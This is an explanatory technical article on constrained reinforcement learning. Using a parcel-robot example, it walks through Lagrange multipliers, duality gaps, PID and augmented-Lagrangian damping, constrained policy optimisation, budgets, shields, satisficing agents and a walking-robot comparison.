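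The first five rounds also raise the average. Each update adds η times the excess, so as long as the multiplier is never reset to zero, the total excess so far equals the multiplier divided by η. After 100 rounds the multiplier is 4.0, so the robot has crossed the zone in 24 rounds instead of 20. After 1,000 rounds the share of rounds with a crossing is down to 20.4%. In any problem where the multiplier stays below some ceiling, the total excess also has a ceiling, so the average excess per round shrinks towards zero.

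The multiplier stays near 4, which is the return the robot gains for each unit the bound is relaxed. The designer does not have to calculate this value in advance. If the fast route's advantage doubled from 4 to 8, the multiplier would rise to about 8 without any change by the designer.

The cycling comes from having only one kind of trip. For the robot with ten kinds of trip, on which the fast route gains 1 to 10 points, the same step size and 20% limit make the multiplier climb more and more slowly until it reaches 8.1 after 26 rounds. At that value the robot takes the fast route only on trips that gain 9 or 10 points, which are exactly 20% of trips. The excess is zero, so the multiplier stops there, and the final policy is the right one. With a limit of 15%, the multiplier would end up moving between 9 and 9.05, and the robot would take the fast route on 20% of trips in some rounds and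 10% in others, so every round would be above or below the limit, but by only five percentage points.

### What zero duality gap guarantees

The procedure looks for good multipliers as well as a good policy, and it isn't obvious that the best multipliers lead to the best constrained return. The theory that settles this starts from the dual function, which is the highest value of L for given multipliers:

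D(λ) = maximum over π of L(π, λ)

A feasible policy has no positive brackets, so its L is at least as high as its return. D(λ) is therefore never below the best feasible return, for any multipliers. For the parcel robot, D is 10 at λ = 0, 8.4 at λ = 2, 6.8 at λ = 4 and 7 at λ = 5. The duality gap is the difference between the lowest value of D and the best feasible return. Here both are 6.8, so the gap is zero.

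*Constrained Reinforcement Learning Has Zero Duality Gap* (2019) proves that the gap is zero for constrained reinforcement learning in general, provided the policy can come from a sufficiently broad class. This is somewhat surprising because, as *State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2021) notes, the return and the costs are not concave functions of the policy, and problems without that property often have a gap. The result holds because the return and the costs are linear in the visit frequencies, as the linear programme showed.

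Using multipliers therefore loses no return in principle. Finding them is also fairly easy, because D has only one variable per constraint and is convex, so any local minimum is also a global minimum.

The result has several limits:

- It concerns values, not policies. Always taking the fast route also gives L = 6.8 at λ = 4, and this policy breaks the bound.
- It doesn't promise that training will find the maximum of L. The 2019 paper says plainly that the theory does not make every problem solvable.
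- For policies represented by a neural network, the paper proves only that the gap is approximately zero, and only if the network can represent a rich enough set of policies.
- It can fail when the policy may not act at random. The parcel robot's best non-random policy within the bound earns 6, while the lowest value of D is still 6.8, so the gap is 0.8.
- It can fail when the designer doesn't know exactly how the environment behaves. *Rectified Robust Policy Optimization for Model-Uncertain Constrained Reinforcement Learning without Strong Duality* (2025) gives an example in which a transition probability may lie anywhere in a range. The gap is positive in this example, and it disappears when the range shrinks to a single value.

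### Oscillation and how to damp it

The parcel robot jumps straight to the best policy in each round. Real training changes the policy gradually, but oscillation is still common. *Last-Iterate Convergence for Constrained MDPs* (Lu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) shows it on a problem almost identical to the robot's. One action earns a reward of 1, and the other earns nothing but has to make up at least 70% of choices. The best policy takes the rewarded action 30% of the time. A standard multiplier method from 2020, run for 1,000 rounds, kept oscillating around this policy.

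The share of crossings swings above and below 20% because the multiplier is a running total of past violations. While the share falls from 100% towards 20%, the robot is still breaking the bound, so the multiplier keeps rising. By the time the share reaches 20%, the multiplier is too high and pushes the share further down. The multiplier then falls slowly until it is too low, and the share climbs past 20% again.

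Engineers who design thermostats and cruise controls know this problem. Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel (2020), in *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods*, observe that the usual multiplier update is what control engineers call integral control, in which the correction depends only on the accumulated error. They add the other two parts of a standard proportional-integral-derivative (PID) controller. If *e* is the current excess C(π) − *d*, the multiplier is roughly

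max(0, K_P × *e* + K_I × (sum of all *e* so far) + K_D × (latest change in *e*))

where K_P, K_I and K_D are settings that the designer chooses.

Suppose the accumulated part of the parcel robot's multiplier has reached 4, and K_P is 5. If the robot crosses on 40% of trips, the proportional part adds 5 × 0.2 = 1, which raises the multiplier to 5 and makes fast trips less attractive. If it crosses on 10% of trips, the multiplier falls to 3.5 and fast trips become more attractive. At 20%, the multiplier is 4 and the robot has no reason to change. With the accumulated part alone, a multiplier of 4 gives the robot no reason to change, however often it crosses.

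The derivative part reacts to trends. If the share of crossings rises from 10% to 18% in one round, a K_D of 5 adds 0.4 to the multiplier, even though the robot hasn't broken the bound yet.

Stooke and colleagues report that their PID control method set a new state of the art on Safety Gym, a set of simulated robot tasks with hazards to avoid, and that it was less sensitive to its settings. But in *Saute RL* (2022), which proposes a rival method, PID control performed only about as well as the plain multiplier method, even after considerable tuning. When a simulated car had to drive to a goal, the average safety cost during training was 13.7 with PID control and 16.7 without it, but the safety cost in the worst 1% of episodes was at least 83 with PID control and at least 64 without it. On a robot arm task, neither version converged. Damping probably helps most when oscillation is the main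 problem, and it adds settings that the designer has to choose.

### Making the last policy meet the bound

Many proofs about multiplier methods concern the average of all the policies produced during training. Using this average requires storing every policy and drawing one at random each time the agent runs. Lu, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Augmented Lagrangian Method for Last-Iterate Convergence for Constrained MDPs*, note that practitioners instead deploy the final policy, to which the proofs don't apply. For the parcel robot, stopping training after round 10 gives a policy that never crosses the zone, while stopping after round 11 gives one that always does. Drawing a stored policy once for each robot would be no better, because about one robot in five would cross the wet floor on every trip.

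Researchers have therefore looked for methods whose last policy is good. *Learning Deterministic Policies with Policy Gradients in Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (2025) describes the aim as a guarantee for the last policy that holds under several constraints at once and doesn't weaken as the number of states and actions grows. Earlier methods with guarantees for the last policy often handled only one constraint.

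The augmented Lagrangian method, which Lu's group proposed for this purpose in May 2026, adds a penalty on the square of the excess. For the parcel robot with λ = 4 and a penalty parameter of 5, the objective becomes

6 + 4*p* − 4(*p* − 0.2) − (5/2)(*p* − 0.2)² = 6.8 − 2.5(*p* − 0.2)²

where *p* is again the share of fast trips. Without the square, every *p* gives 6.8. With it, the objective has a single peak at *p* = 0.2. The square applies to the average over many trips, so it is not something the robot can receive as a reward on one trip. In practice, the algorithm uses a weight of 4 + 5(*p* − 0.2) in the combined reward and updates it as *p* changes.

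This is the same weight as in the proportional control example. Ramirez and colleagues describe the two methods as equivalent when the controller has only its proportional and integral parts. They tested such a controller on minimising cos *x* while keeping sin *x* below a limit, a problem that no fixed weight can solve. The plain multiplier update doesn't converge there either. With enough damping, the controller found the right answer at every limit they tried. A short calculation shows that a limit of 0.5 requires a proportional setting of about 1.54.

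Lu's group proved that the last policy their method produces comes within any chosen error of both the best return and the limit. On Safety-Gymnasium, a successor to Safety Gym, the method performed about as well as two established methods. A very large penalty parameter makes the objective hard to optimise, so it still has to be chosen with some care.

In October 2026 the same researchers published the other paper, which uses a bonus for randomness instead. The bonus is τ times the entropy of the policy, a measure of how evenly it spreads its choices. For any given multiplier there is then only one best policy. The parcel robot's is

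*p* = 1 / (1 + e^((λ − 4)/τ))

With τ = 0.1, the share of fast trips falls smoothly from 50% at a multiplier of 4 to 12% at 4.2, where it previously dropped from 100% to 0%. Running the same calculation as before, with a step size of 1, gives a different ending:

| Round | Multiplier | Share of fast trips |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 3.20 | 100% |
| 6 | 4.00 | 50% |
| 7 | 4.30 | 5% |
| 8 | 4.15 | 19% |
| 9 | 4.13 | 21% |
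| 10 | 4.14 | 20% |

The multiplier settles at about 4.14, and the policy at 20%.

To speed up convergence, the researchers also shrink the multiplier slightly at every update, by a factor that depends on a setting μ. The multiplier then stops changing when the excess equals μλ, so the final policy slightly exceeds the limit. With μ = 0.01 and a multiplier near 4, the parcel robot would cross on about 24% of trips. The method therefore guarantees only that the final policy comes close to the limit, and how close depends on τ and μ. A designer who needs the original limit to hold can use a much smaller μ or train against a tighter limit.

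According to the two proofs, halving the error takes, in the worst case, 64 times as many policy updates with the augmented Lagrangian and about 11 times as many with the October method. The proofs cover only problems small enough for the software to store a table of all states and actions, and one simple family of policies for larger problems. They don't cover neural networks. The October experiments used the two-action problem and grids of 21 and 25 states, so they demonstrate the principle but aren't yet evidence about robots.

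### Bounds that are impossible or slow to learn

All these methods assume that some policy meets the bounds. In the earlier case where the parcel robot's slow route also crosses wet floor on 30% of trips, the multiplier rises by 0.1 per round even when the robot always takes that route, and after 1,000 rounds it is above 100. The combined reward then consists almost entirely of penalties, and the 4-point difference between the two routes has little effect. Ramirez and colleagues suggest using a multiplier that never stops growing as a diagnostic, because it is often a sign that no policy can meet the bound.

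A bound that is possible but slow to learn looks the same at first as an impossible one. The multiplier grows until the agent learns to meet the bound, and may be enormous by then. Roy and colleagues simulated this case with their impossible limit on touching the ground. Training collapsed because the growing multiplier made each policy update larger than the last, and the networks that predict future reward and cost diverged.

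Their remedy keeps the multipliers on a fixed scale. Each constraint has an underlying parameter *z*, which the training procedure raises or lowers in place of the multiplier. A formula called softmax then turns these parameters into weights:

λₖ = e^(*z*ₖ) / (e^(*a*₀) + e^(*z*₁) + e^(*z*₂) + …)

where *a*₀ is a constant. The main reward gets whatever is left, λ₀ = 1 − λ₁ − λ₂ − …, so all the weights add up to 1. The parcel robot's price of 4 corresponds to a weight of 0.8 on the cost and 0.2 on the reward, which ranks policies in the same order as before. If *z* keeps growing, the cost's weight approaches 1 and the reward's weight approaches 0, but the combined reward never becomes large, which kept training stable in the test.

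### Five bounds met and the task abandoned

Normalised multipliers can leave the main reward with little weight when there are many constraints. For example, if *a*₀ is 0 and the agent is breaking five bounds, each with *z* = 3, then each constraint has a weight of about 0.2 and the main reward has a weight of 0.01.

Roy and colleagues encountered this problem in the Arena, the small map where they had searched for fixed weights. They added bounds on speed and on touching the ground to the three earlier bounds on the marker, lava and energy. When they imposed one bound at a time, the agent learned to meet it and reach the goal within 3 million steps. After 10 million steps with all five bounds at once, the agent met every bound but did not reach the goal.

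The bounds didn't require this, since later runs showed that some policies met all five, reached the goal, and earned a higher return. But an agent that has settled into a safe routine has to pass through policies that break some bounds to reach a better one, and the multipliers penalize those intermediate policies.

The researchers fixed this in two stages. First they added a success constraint, which required the agent to reach its goal in at least 99% of episodes. The multiplier for this constraint grows while the agent falls short of that rate, so the task can carry enough weight against the other bounds. The agent then learned to reach the goal and meet all five bounds. However, success is rare early in training, so the new constraint gives the agent little information about how to improve.

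The main reward is more informative because it also includes a small amount for progress towards the goal. In the second stage, Roy and colleagues therefore set the main reward's weight to the larger of λ₀ and the success constraint's multiplier. They call this a bootstrap constraint. In the example with five bounds at *z* = 3, a success constraint at *z* = 5 has a weight of about 0.59, and the main reward's own weight is 0.004. Using the larger weight makes progress towards the goal count nearly 150 times as much. Training was much faster with this version, and it gave the best results.

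A success constraint adds another threshold for the designer to set. If the best policy within the other bounds reaches the goal in only 90% of episodes, a 99% requirement makes the problem infeasible. This may be why Roy and colleagues required only 80% in OpenWorld, their larger map, which has mountains, tunnels, multi-storey buildings and 50 pads that launch the character into the air. The agent learned to complete the task while meeting four bounds, on touching the ground, lava, the marker and energy, but training took up to 50 million steps. The researchers don't report a search over fixed weights on this map, so the result shows that the method can work in a more realistic game, but not how much searching it saves there.

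### What the designer still chooses

The designer now has to choose a step size for the multiplier instead of guessing a penalty weight. Ramirez and colleagues argue that this choice is easier, because a poor step size affects how well the procedure solves the problem, while a poor weight changes which problem it solves. In their classifier experiment, none of the 20 penalty weights hit the 70% target, but 15 of the same 20 values worked as step sizes. The five smallest failed because the multiplier grew too slowly to reach the right value before training ended. The parcel robot's multiplier also grows too slowly with a step size of 0.01. It rises by 0.008 per round, so the robot takes the fast route every time for the first 500 rounds.

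The multiplier also moves up and down with noise in the cost estimates. In the Arena, Roy and colleagues measured each cost over the latest 2,000 steps. A character with a true lava rate of 1% spends 20 of these steps in lava on average. Even if lava steps were independent, the count would fall below 16 or above 24 about a third of the time, which would put the measured rate off by more than 0.2 percentage points. Lava steps come in runs, so the estimates are noisier than this.

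Averaging over more steps reduces the noise, but the older steps come from earlier versions of the policy. When Roy and colleagues updated the multipliers often using large samples that included these older steps, the multipliers overshot badly. Freezing the policy while the software collects a fresh sample avoids the older steps but slows training. As a compromise, they updated the policy every 200 steps and the multipliers every 2,000. They also trained a separate network to predict each cost, because a single network for the combined reward would have had to relearn its predictions whenever a multiplier changed.

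The last choice is whether the policy or the multiplier should learn faster. In *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis*, Szepesvári simulates both options on a problem with one state and two actions, where the agent has to take the less rewarding action at least half the time. Only the quantity that changes slowly converges. When the policy was slower, it settled on taking the less rewarding action 50% of the time. When the multiplier was slower, the policy kept swinging between 0% and 100%, because it had time to reach the best response to each multiplier, as the parcel robot does in every round. Szepesvári remarks that nearly all the papers he had seen with two learning speeds make the multiplier slower. He adds that even with the slower policy, convergence was slow in his simulation, and that he knew of no complete analysis of that method.

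His objection applies when the best response to a multiplier is an extreme policy. An entropy bonus removes this condition, and the October 2026 method uses a slow multiplier with a policy that follows it closely. Without such a bonus or some form of damping, the designer should let the multiplier learn faster than the policy. But a fast multiplier follows every error in the cost estimates, so it needs larger samples or a policy that changes slowly enough to average out the errors.

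## Enforcing a bound without putting a price on it

A multiplier sets the penalty for violating a bound, and until training has raised it far enough, the agent earns more reward by violating the bound. Other methods try to ensure that no amount of reward can make up for a violation. They restrict which policies training can move to, which actions the agent can take, or which policies count as better. Some of these methods still trade reward against violations, though the trade-off is harder to see.

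### Restricting each update

Achiam, Held and colleagues (2017), in *Constrained Policy Optimization*, apply the bound to every update of the policy. Their method, CPO, looks for the policy with the highest estimated return that satisfies two conditions:

current cost + estimated change in cost ≤ *d*

average divergence from the current policy ≤ δ

The divergence measures how differently two policies choose their actions. The policies that are close enough to the current one form the "trust region".

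Suppose the parcel robot takes the fast route on a share *p* = 5% of trips, and δ is 0.01. For small changes, the second condition lets *p* move by at most

√(2δ*p*(1 − *p*))

which is about 3 percentage points here. The fast route earns more, so each update takes the largest step allowed, and *p* goes from 5% to 8.1%, 11.9% and 16.5%. The next step would reach 21.8%, but the bound stops it at 20%, where it stays. No policy along the way breaks the bound, and the last one is the right one.

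The parcel robot makes only one decision per trip, so the estimated change in cost is exact. In longer tasks, a new policy also changes which situations the agent gets into. *Cantelli Constrained Policy Optimization* (2026) explains that CPO's estimates use only data from the current policy. They are accurate for very small changes and less so for larger ones. Achiam and colleagues prove that the new policy's cost is at most

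*d* + √(2δ)γε / (1 − γ)²

where ε is the largest change in expected future cost, in any state, from choosing the next action with the new policy instead of the old one.

This guarantee can be very weak. With γ = 0.99, δ = 0.01 and ε = 0.1, the second term is 140. At that discount factor, the discounted total of an indicator cost can't exceed 100, so the formula rules nothing out.

Neural networks require further approximations. CPO approximates the reward and the cost as linear near the current policy, then shortens the step until the sampled estimates meet the constraint. If the policy is already over the limit and no allowed step would bring it back, CPO ignores the reward and only reduces the cost. Achiam and colleagues also add a safety margin to the cost, based on the predicted probability of entering an unsafe state soon.

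In tests of Constrained Policy Optimization (CPO), simulated robots earned reward for running in a wide circle but had to stay within a narrower area. CPO kept the constraint cost close to its limit more consistently than a multiplier method did. Under the multiplier method, a four-legged robot roughly met the limit until it learned to run, and then the constraint cost rose faster than the multiplier could adjust.

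A more recent comparison is less favourable to CPO. *CSPO* (Belouadah, Kubler and Le Traon, 2026) tested a dozen methods on nine simulated tasks with a cost limit of 25 per episode. CPO finished above the limit on at least four tasks, with average costs between 26.9 and 33.3. A standard multiplier method also finished above the limit on four, with costs between 25.5 and 30.5. The researchers were proposing a rival to both methods, so they had no obvious reason to favour either.

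Two variants change how the update respects the bound:

- **Projection.** Yang, Narasimhan and colleagues (2020), in *Projection-Based Constrained Policy Optimization*, first take a step that ignores the bound and then move to the nearest policy that meets it. The parcel robot would go from 16.5% to 21.8% and back to 20%. They report 3.5 times fewer violations and about 15% more reward than earlier methods on four tasks. In the 2026 comparison, however, projection earned a return of 1,729 with a four-legged robot, against 3,056 for CPO at a similar cost.
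- **A barrier.** Milosevic, Müller and Scherf (2025), in *Central Path Proximal Policy Optimization*, describe a method called C-TRPO that adds a term to the divergence. If an update uses a share *u* of the remaining allowance, the term is −*u* − log(1 − *u*). This is 0.19 at half the allowance and 1.4 at 90%, and it grows without limit as *u* approaches 1. An update can therefore never use the whole allowance. But *u* is again an estimate, and C-TRPO finished above the limit on three of the nine tasks.

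All these methods bound an average, so individual episodes can far exceed the bound. They also need more computation per update than a multiplier does. *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs* (2025) attributes CPO's extra computation to the small optimisation problem it solves at every step.

### A budget for every episode

To limit the cost of every episode, the agent needs to know how much it has already used. Sootla, Cowen-Rivers and colleagues (2022), in *Sauté RL*, add the remaining budget *z* to what the agent observes. It starts at the threshold *d*, and after each step the software updates it:

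*z* ← (*z* − cost) / γ

The update divides by the cost's discount factor γ because later costs count less. The researchers set this factor to 1 in their experiments, so the update is plain subtraction. While *z* is at least 0, the agent receives the ordinary task reward. Once *z* is negative, it receives a large penalty at every step instead.

Suppose a game character has a budget of three lava steps and the penalty is 200:

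| Step | Budget before | In lava? | Budget after | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | yes | 2 | task reward |
| 2 | 2 | no | 2 | task reward |
| 3 | 2 | yes | 1 | task reward |
| 4 | 1 | yes | 0 | task reward |
| 5 | 0 | no | 0 | task reward |
| 6 | 0 | yes | −1 | task reward |
| 7 | −1 | no | −1 | −200 |
| 8 | −1 | no | −1 | −200 |

The cost is never negative, so an overspent budget can't recover. At step 5, the character can see that it has no budget left and can learn to stay out of the lava. Because this rule checks the budget before each step, a fourth lava step at the very end of the episode would go unpunished. A designer can prevent this by checking the budget after each step.

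Any standard algorithm can train the agent without a multiplier. Sootla and colleagues prove that if the penalty is infinite and some policy avoids it, the best policy stays within the budget with probability one.

Software can't use an infinite penalty, however, and enough reward can outweigh a finite one. If overspending incurs a single penalty of 200, a policy with a 1% chance of overspending loses 2 points on average. If taking that risk gains 3 points, the agent should take it. Raising the penalty makes this less likely, but only up to a point. On a double-pendulum task, raising it from 0 to 100 reduced the number of episodes with unusually high costs, but values of 10,000 and 100,000 increased the number again. The researchers attribute this increase to numerical problems, because the penalties were so much larger than the task's ordinary costs, which were between 0 and 1.

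The tests used five training runs per method and 100 episodes per run. On a pendulum swing-up task, no episode exceeded the budget with this method, while some did with CPO and the multiplier methods. This is good evidence that the method stays within the budget, but not proof that it always does, because 500 episodes without a violation are compatible with a true violation rate of up to about 0.6%. On a harder navigation task, a few of the method's episodes exceeded the budget.

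The agent has to see the budget. In another experiment, researchers hid it in the double-pendulum task, and the agent left much of the budget unused and performed worse. Showing the budget also lets one policy work under several limits. Policies trained with budgets drawn at random between 5 and 100 worked at 40, 60 and 80 without retraining.

Each constraint adds another quantity for the agent to observe, which can slow learning. Sootla and colleagues did not test their method with several constraints at once, and it does not prevent violations during training.

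### Ending the episode

A simpler approach is to end the episode when the agent breaks the bound, so that it loses all later reward. Doing this every time can make learning difficult, because an agent early in training breaks many bounds and its episodes end before it has learned much.

Chane-Sane and colleagues (2024) use a softer version for legged robots, which they call constraints as terminations. A violation ends the episode with probability δ, which is larger for worse violations. If a joint slightly exceeds its torque limit, the chance of termination might be small, while a serious violation might make termination certain. The software can do this without stopping the simulation, by multiplying all later rewards by 1 − δ.

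The parcel robot earns −1 per step and 12 on delivery. If the first of the fast route's two steps enters the wet zone, the route's average return is

−1 + (1 − δ)(−1 + 12) = 10 − 11δ

The slow route earns 6, so the robot takes the fast route if δ is below about 0.36 and the slow route if it is above. Termination therefore also lets the robot trade violations for reward. A violation takes away δ times the reward that the robot could still have earned. The advantage over a fixed penalty weight is that this penalty scales with the rewards. If the designer doubled every reward, the robot would still switch routes at about 0.36.

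The method works only if the agent can expect positive total reward from the rest of the episode. A robot that collects −1 at every step and has no prospect of making a delivery would gain by driving into the wet zone to end the episode. Designers therefore have to keep the value of continuing positive, for example by rewarding progress instead of penalising time.

### Blocking the action

A shield is a program that checks each action before the agent carries it out and blocks those that could lead to a violation. To build one, the designer needs a model of what each action can lead to. The software then works backwards from the violations:

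1. Mark every state that breaks the bound.
2. Mark every state in which each available action might lead to a marked state.
3. Repeat step 2 until there are no new states to mark.
4. In each unmarked state, block the actions that might lead to a marked state.

For example, a robot moving at full speed half a metre from the wet zone may be unable to stop in time. Step 2 marks this state even though the floor there is dry, so the shield makes the robot slow down earlier.

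If the model includes everything that can happen and the robot starts in an unmarked state, the robot never enters the wet zone, even on its first day of training. No reward can change this, because the robot can't carry out a blocked action. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) warns against confusing multiplier methods with this kind of hard filter, and says physical systems often need safeguards during training and after deployment.

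The main difficulty is deciding what to include in the model. The guarantee doesn't hold on a slippery patch that the model leaves out. But if the model includes every remote possibility, such as a sudden brake failure, the shield may mark the starting state as unsafe and leave the robot with no allowed actions.

Some designers avoid this by allowing any action that is nearly as good as the best one available. Holgado-Sánchez, Arias and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithms for learning value-aligned policies considering admissibility relaxation*, simulate a truck that brings water to four villages in a drought. Before each move, the software predicts how equally each option would distribute the water among the villagers. It allows only moves whose predicted result is within a margin of the most equal one, and the truck learns which of these lead to the most equal distribution in the long run.

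The most equal move always qualifies, so the truck always has an allowed move. But the rule compares moves with one another instead of with a threshold, so it doesn't guarantee any particular level of equality. A second version adds a minimum level, which the truck respects only as far as possible.

### Giving the bound strict priority

Thresholded lexicographic ordering ranks any policy that meets the bound above any policy that breaks it, and uses reward only to rank the policies that meet it. This is the same preference as in a constrained Markov decision process, so the parcel robot's 20% policy ranks first. That policy is hard to learn with an algorithm that chooses one action at a time.

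Q-learning is a common algorithm that estimates how much reward will follow each action in each state. A designer can have it estimate the future total of the bounded attribute in the same way. In each state, the agent then discards the actions whose expected total exceeds the threshold and picks the remaining action with the highest expected reward.

This simple rule can break a bound that the agent could have met. Suppose a trip may include at most one wet crossing, and a flood forces the robot to make one in the first corridor. At the next junction, the fast route adds one wet crossing and the slow route adds none. The fast route's expected number of future wet crossings is 1, which is within the threshold, so the robot takes it and ends the trip with two.

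The rule can also waste reward. Suppose both crossings are optional, and the first gains 10 points while the second gains 1. The robot will cross at the second junction, because a future cost of 1 is allowed. The fast route at the first junction therefore has an expected future cost of 2, so the robot discards it. The robot makes the crossing worth 1 point instead of the one worth 10.

Both errors arise because the rule compares the threshold with future cost alone. If the robot also observes its remaining budget, as in *Sauté RL*, it can use that as the threshold at each junction. In the flooded corridor, it would have no budget left at the second junction and would take the slow route.

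Strict priority can also sacrifice any amount of reward for the smallest improvement on the bound. This happens when no policy meets the bound and the ordering ranks policies by how far they exceed it. Smith, Pihlakas and Klassert, in *A brief review of the reasons multi-objective RL could be important*, prefer a flexible trade-off that penalises large losses much more heavily than small ones. On a toy problem about carrying breakable bottles, their agent learned faster than one that had to reach a safety threshold before it considered performance. Their method accepts small violations in exchange for enough reward, so it suits preferences better than firm requirements.

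### Having nothing to maximise

All the methods so far maximise reward within the bounds. A satisficing agent (the term comes from the economist Herbert Simon) instead accepts any policy that is good enough. For example, the warehouse might require an average return of at least 6.4 and crossings on at most 20% of trips. The parcel robot's return is 6 + 4*p*, where *p* is the share of fast trips, so any *p* from 10% to 20% meets both requirements.

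Jobst Heitzig and colleagues have designed agents that aim for a stated range, which they call an aspiration. In a simple version, the agent aims for a single expected total within the range. It first works out the lowest and highest totals it could achieve, and then mixes actions to reach its target. To average 6.8, the parcel robot takes the fast route with probability

(6.8 − 6) / (10 − 6) = 0.2

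In a task with several steps, the agent also has to set a target for each situation it might reach next. Suppose two situations are equally likely, and the agent could earn between 0 and 20 points in the first and between 4 and 8 in the second. Overall, it could average between 2 and 14. A target of 8 is halfway between these, so the agent aims for the halfway point in each situation, 10 in the first and 6 in the second, which average to the required 8.

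The argument for giving an agent a moderate target is that maximising tends to produce extreme behaviour. If driving slightly closer to people saves a little time, a robot that maximises speed will drive as close as its bounds allow. Errors in the reward make this worse, because training favours policies whose reward is mistakenly high. An agent with a moderate target has no such reason to look for them. However, the target must set an upper limit on reward, because the policy that a maximiser would choose also satisfies a requirement of "at least 6.4".

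One objection is that many policies usually meet the target, so there has to be a way to choose among them. A robot that has to average 50 deliveries a day could deliver 50 every day or 100 every other day, and it could take its usual corridors or cut through the staff canteen. If the designer doesn't specify a way to choose, the result may depend on something arbitrary, such as the order in which the software lists the actions.

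Heitzig and colleagues see this freedom as useful, because the agent can apply further safety criteria without missing its target. For example, it might prefer policies that have little randomness or change little in its surroundings. But an agent that maximises a safety criterion may take that criterion to extremes. Choosing at random among the policies that meet the target avoids this, and is reasonably safe if most of them are harmless. If the target is difficult, few policies may meet it, and all of them may be extreme.

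### The six approaches on the parcel robot

The table shows what each approach would do with the 20% bound if it worked as intended.

| Approach | Resulting behaviour | 20% mixture? |
|---|---|---|
| Restricted updates | Fast route on a random 20% of trips | yes |
| Budget of 0.2 crossings per trip | Always slow | no |
| Budget of 20 crossings per 100 trips | Fast route on exactly 20 trips in each 100 | same average, without chance |
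| Ending the trip on wet floor | Always slow | no |
| Shield around the wet floor | Always slow | no |
| Strict priority when ranking policies | Fast route on a random 20% of trips | yes |
| Strict priority when choosing actions | Always slow | no |
| Aspiration of 6.8 points per trip | Fast route on a random 20% of trips | yes |

The approaches that forbid the fast route apply the limit to each trip separately. A fast trip makes one crossing, which is more than the limit of 0.2, so every fast trip fails. To allow some crossings, these approaches have to share the allowance among trips.

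McMahan describes a way to do this for bounds on averages. The agent starts with a budget for the expected total of the bounded attribute and assigns a budget to each possible next situation. The probability-weighted average of these budgets must not exceed the original budget. Suppose 20% of trips carry urgent parcels. The robot can allow one crossing on urgent trips and none on the others, because 0.2 × 1 + 0.8 × 0 = 0.2. If all parcels are alike, a random draw can decide which trips get the allowance, which gives the 20% mixture.

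Finding the best division is NP-hard when there are many possible next situations. McMahan's algorithm makes the problem manageable by rounding the costs, but its policies may exceed the limit by a small amount that the designer chooses.

A shield can also use a random draw. If it lifts the block on a random 20% of trips, the robot will take the fast route whenever it can, so it will cross on 20% of trips from the first day of training. But the designer has to set the 20% by hand, and the robot can't save its crossings for the trips where they gain the most unless the shield takes those gains into account.

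## Constrained training and hand-tuned rewards compared

Constrained training should, in theory, spare the designer the search for penalty weights. How much this helps in practice depends on how well a carefully tuned hand-written reward works. Researchers have compared the two approaches on walking robots and on language models that solve mathematics problems.

In a fair comparison, both methods optimise the same task reward and differ only in how they handle the bounds. Both get the same number of training runs for tuning, including any runs needed to choose thresholds and step sizes. The test measures the bounded attributes as well as task performance, in situations that did not occur in training. Ramirez and colleagues add that the comparison should count the total resources needed to reach an acceptable solution, because a method that uses few resources per run may need many runs. The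 main comparisons below each favour a method developed by the people who ran them, so it matters how much effort those people put into the baseline.

### Eleven bounds on a walking robot

Reward functions for walking robots often have ten or more terms and often take several months to tune, according to *Not Only Rewards But Also Constraints* (Kim, Oh and colleagues, 2023). The researchers kept only three reward terms, for following the commanded velocity, using little torque and moving smoothly. They turned the other requirements into 11 constraints. The table shows the limits for Raibo, a four-legged robot, and the values its policy reached in simulation.

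| Attribute | Limit | Raibo |
|---|---|---|
| Joint angles out of range | 2.5% | 1.5% |
| Joint speeds out of range | 2.5% | 0.4% |
| Joint torques out of range | 2.5% | 0.1% |
| Contact with anything but the feet | 2.5% | 0.2% |
| Body at a bad height or tilt | 2.5% | 0.9% |
| Feet out of step with the planned gait | 25% | 16% |
| Body motion nobody commanded | 0.35 | 0.32 |
| Speed of feet while touching the ground | 0.2 m/s | 0.15 m/s |
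| Foot clearance | at least 7 cm | 11 cm |
| Foot height | 11 cm | 9 cm |
| Asymmetry of movement | 0.1 | 0.07 |

The first six are rates, measured with indicator costs, and the rest are averages. The software can read the joint speed and torque ranges from the robot's description file.

To enforce the limits, Kim's group added a term to the objective for each constraint:

log(*d* − C) / *t*

where C is the expected total cost, *d* is the limit on it, and *t* is a setting. The term acts like a penalty weight of 1 / (*t*(*d* − C)), which grows as the policy approaches the limit. With *t* = 100, the weight is 0.01 when the remaining allowance is 1, and it rises to 1 when the allowance has shrunk to 0.01.

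The logarithm is undefined for a policy that breaks the limit, so the software temporarily raises the limit to just above the policy's current level. For example, if the joint angles are out of range 30% of the time, the temporary limit is 30.05%. This limit tightens as the policy improves.

The baseline was a twelve-term reward function that the researchers had tuned at length for Raibo. On that robot, the two approaches did about equally well, with an average error in following velocity commands of 0.359 for the hand-written reward and 0.367 for constraints. The constrained version reached 0.367 only after the researchers gave it the baseline's velocity reward formula and new coefficients. With its original formula, its error was 0.498.

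They then trained Anymal C, which is twice as heavy as Raibo and has differently shaped legs, using Raibo's settings. They changed only the torque weight, which was adjusted automatically for the robot's mass. With the hand-written reward, the new robot followed commands poorly and held its hips far from their normal position. One of the reward's twelve terms was supposed to keep the hips near that position, but it was too small on the new robot to have much effect. The constrained version still walked well, although its error rose from 0.367 to 0.547 with the baseline's velocity formula.

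This is good evidence that bounds carry over to a new robot better than weights do. It doesn't show how well a hand-written reward can work on Anymal C, because nobody retuned the reward for that robot. The constrained method also needed some adjustment for other robots. Across seven robots weighing 11 to 135 kg, the researchers varied the torque coefficient from 0.001 to 0.03 and adapted several thresholds to body size. For the two-legged Atlas, they chose the range of the hip joints by hand after watching videos of it walking.

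Kim and colleagues also counted rounds of tuning on a simpler problem. A robot trained only to move forward with little torque hit the ground with its body, let its feet slip and didn't trot. Fixing all three faults with penalty weights took nine rounds. A weight of 10,000 on slipping, for example, spoiled the walking, so the researchers reduced it to 1,000. With constraints they needed three rounds, one for each fault.

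The same team ran both searches and hoped for a particular result. It also changed the weights mostly in steps of 100, so a more careful search might have needed fewer rounds. The count illustrates why weights are awkward to tune, but it doesn't measure how many rounds constrained training saves.

The evidence on new terrain is better than usual. The researchers drove Raibo outdoors and recorded about 25 minutes of sensor data. Its joint angles, speeds and torques were out of range 0.7%, 0.1% and 0.2% of the time, respectively, well within the limit of 2.5%. The researchers could not check the other eight constraints directly with the robot's sensors.

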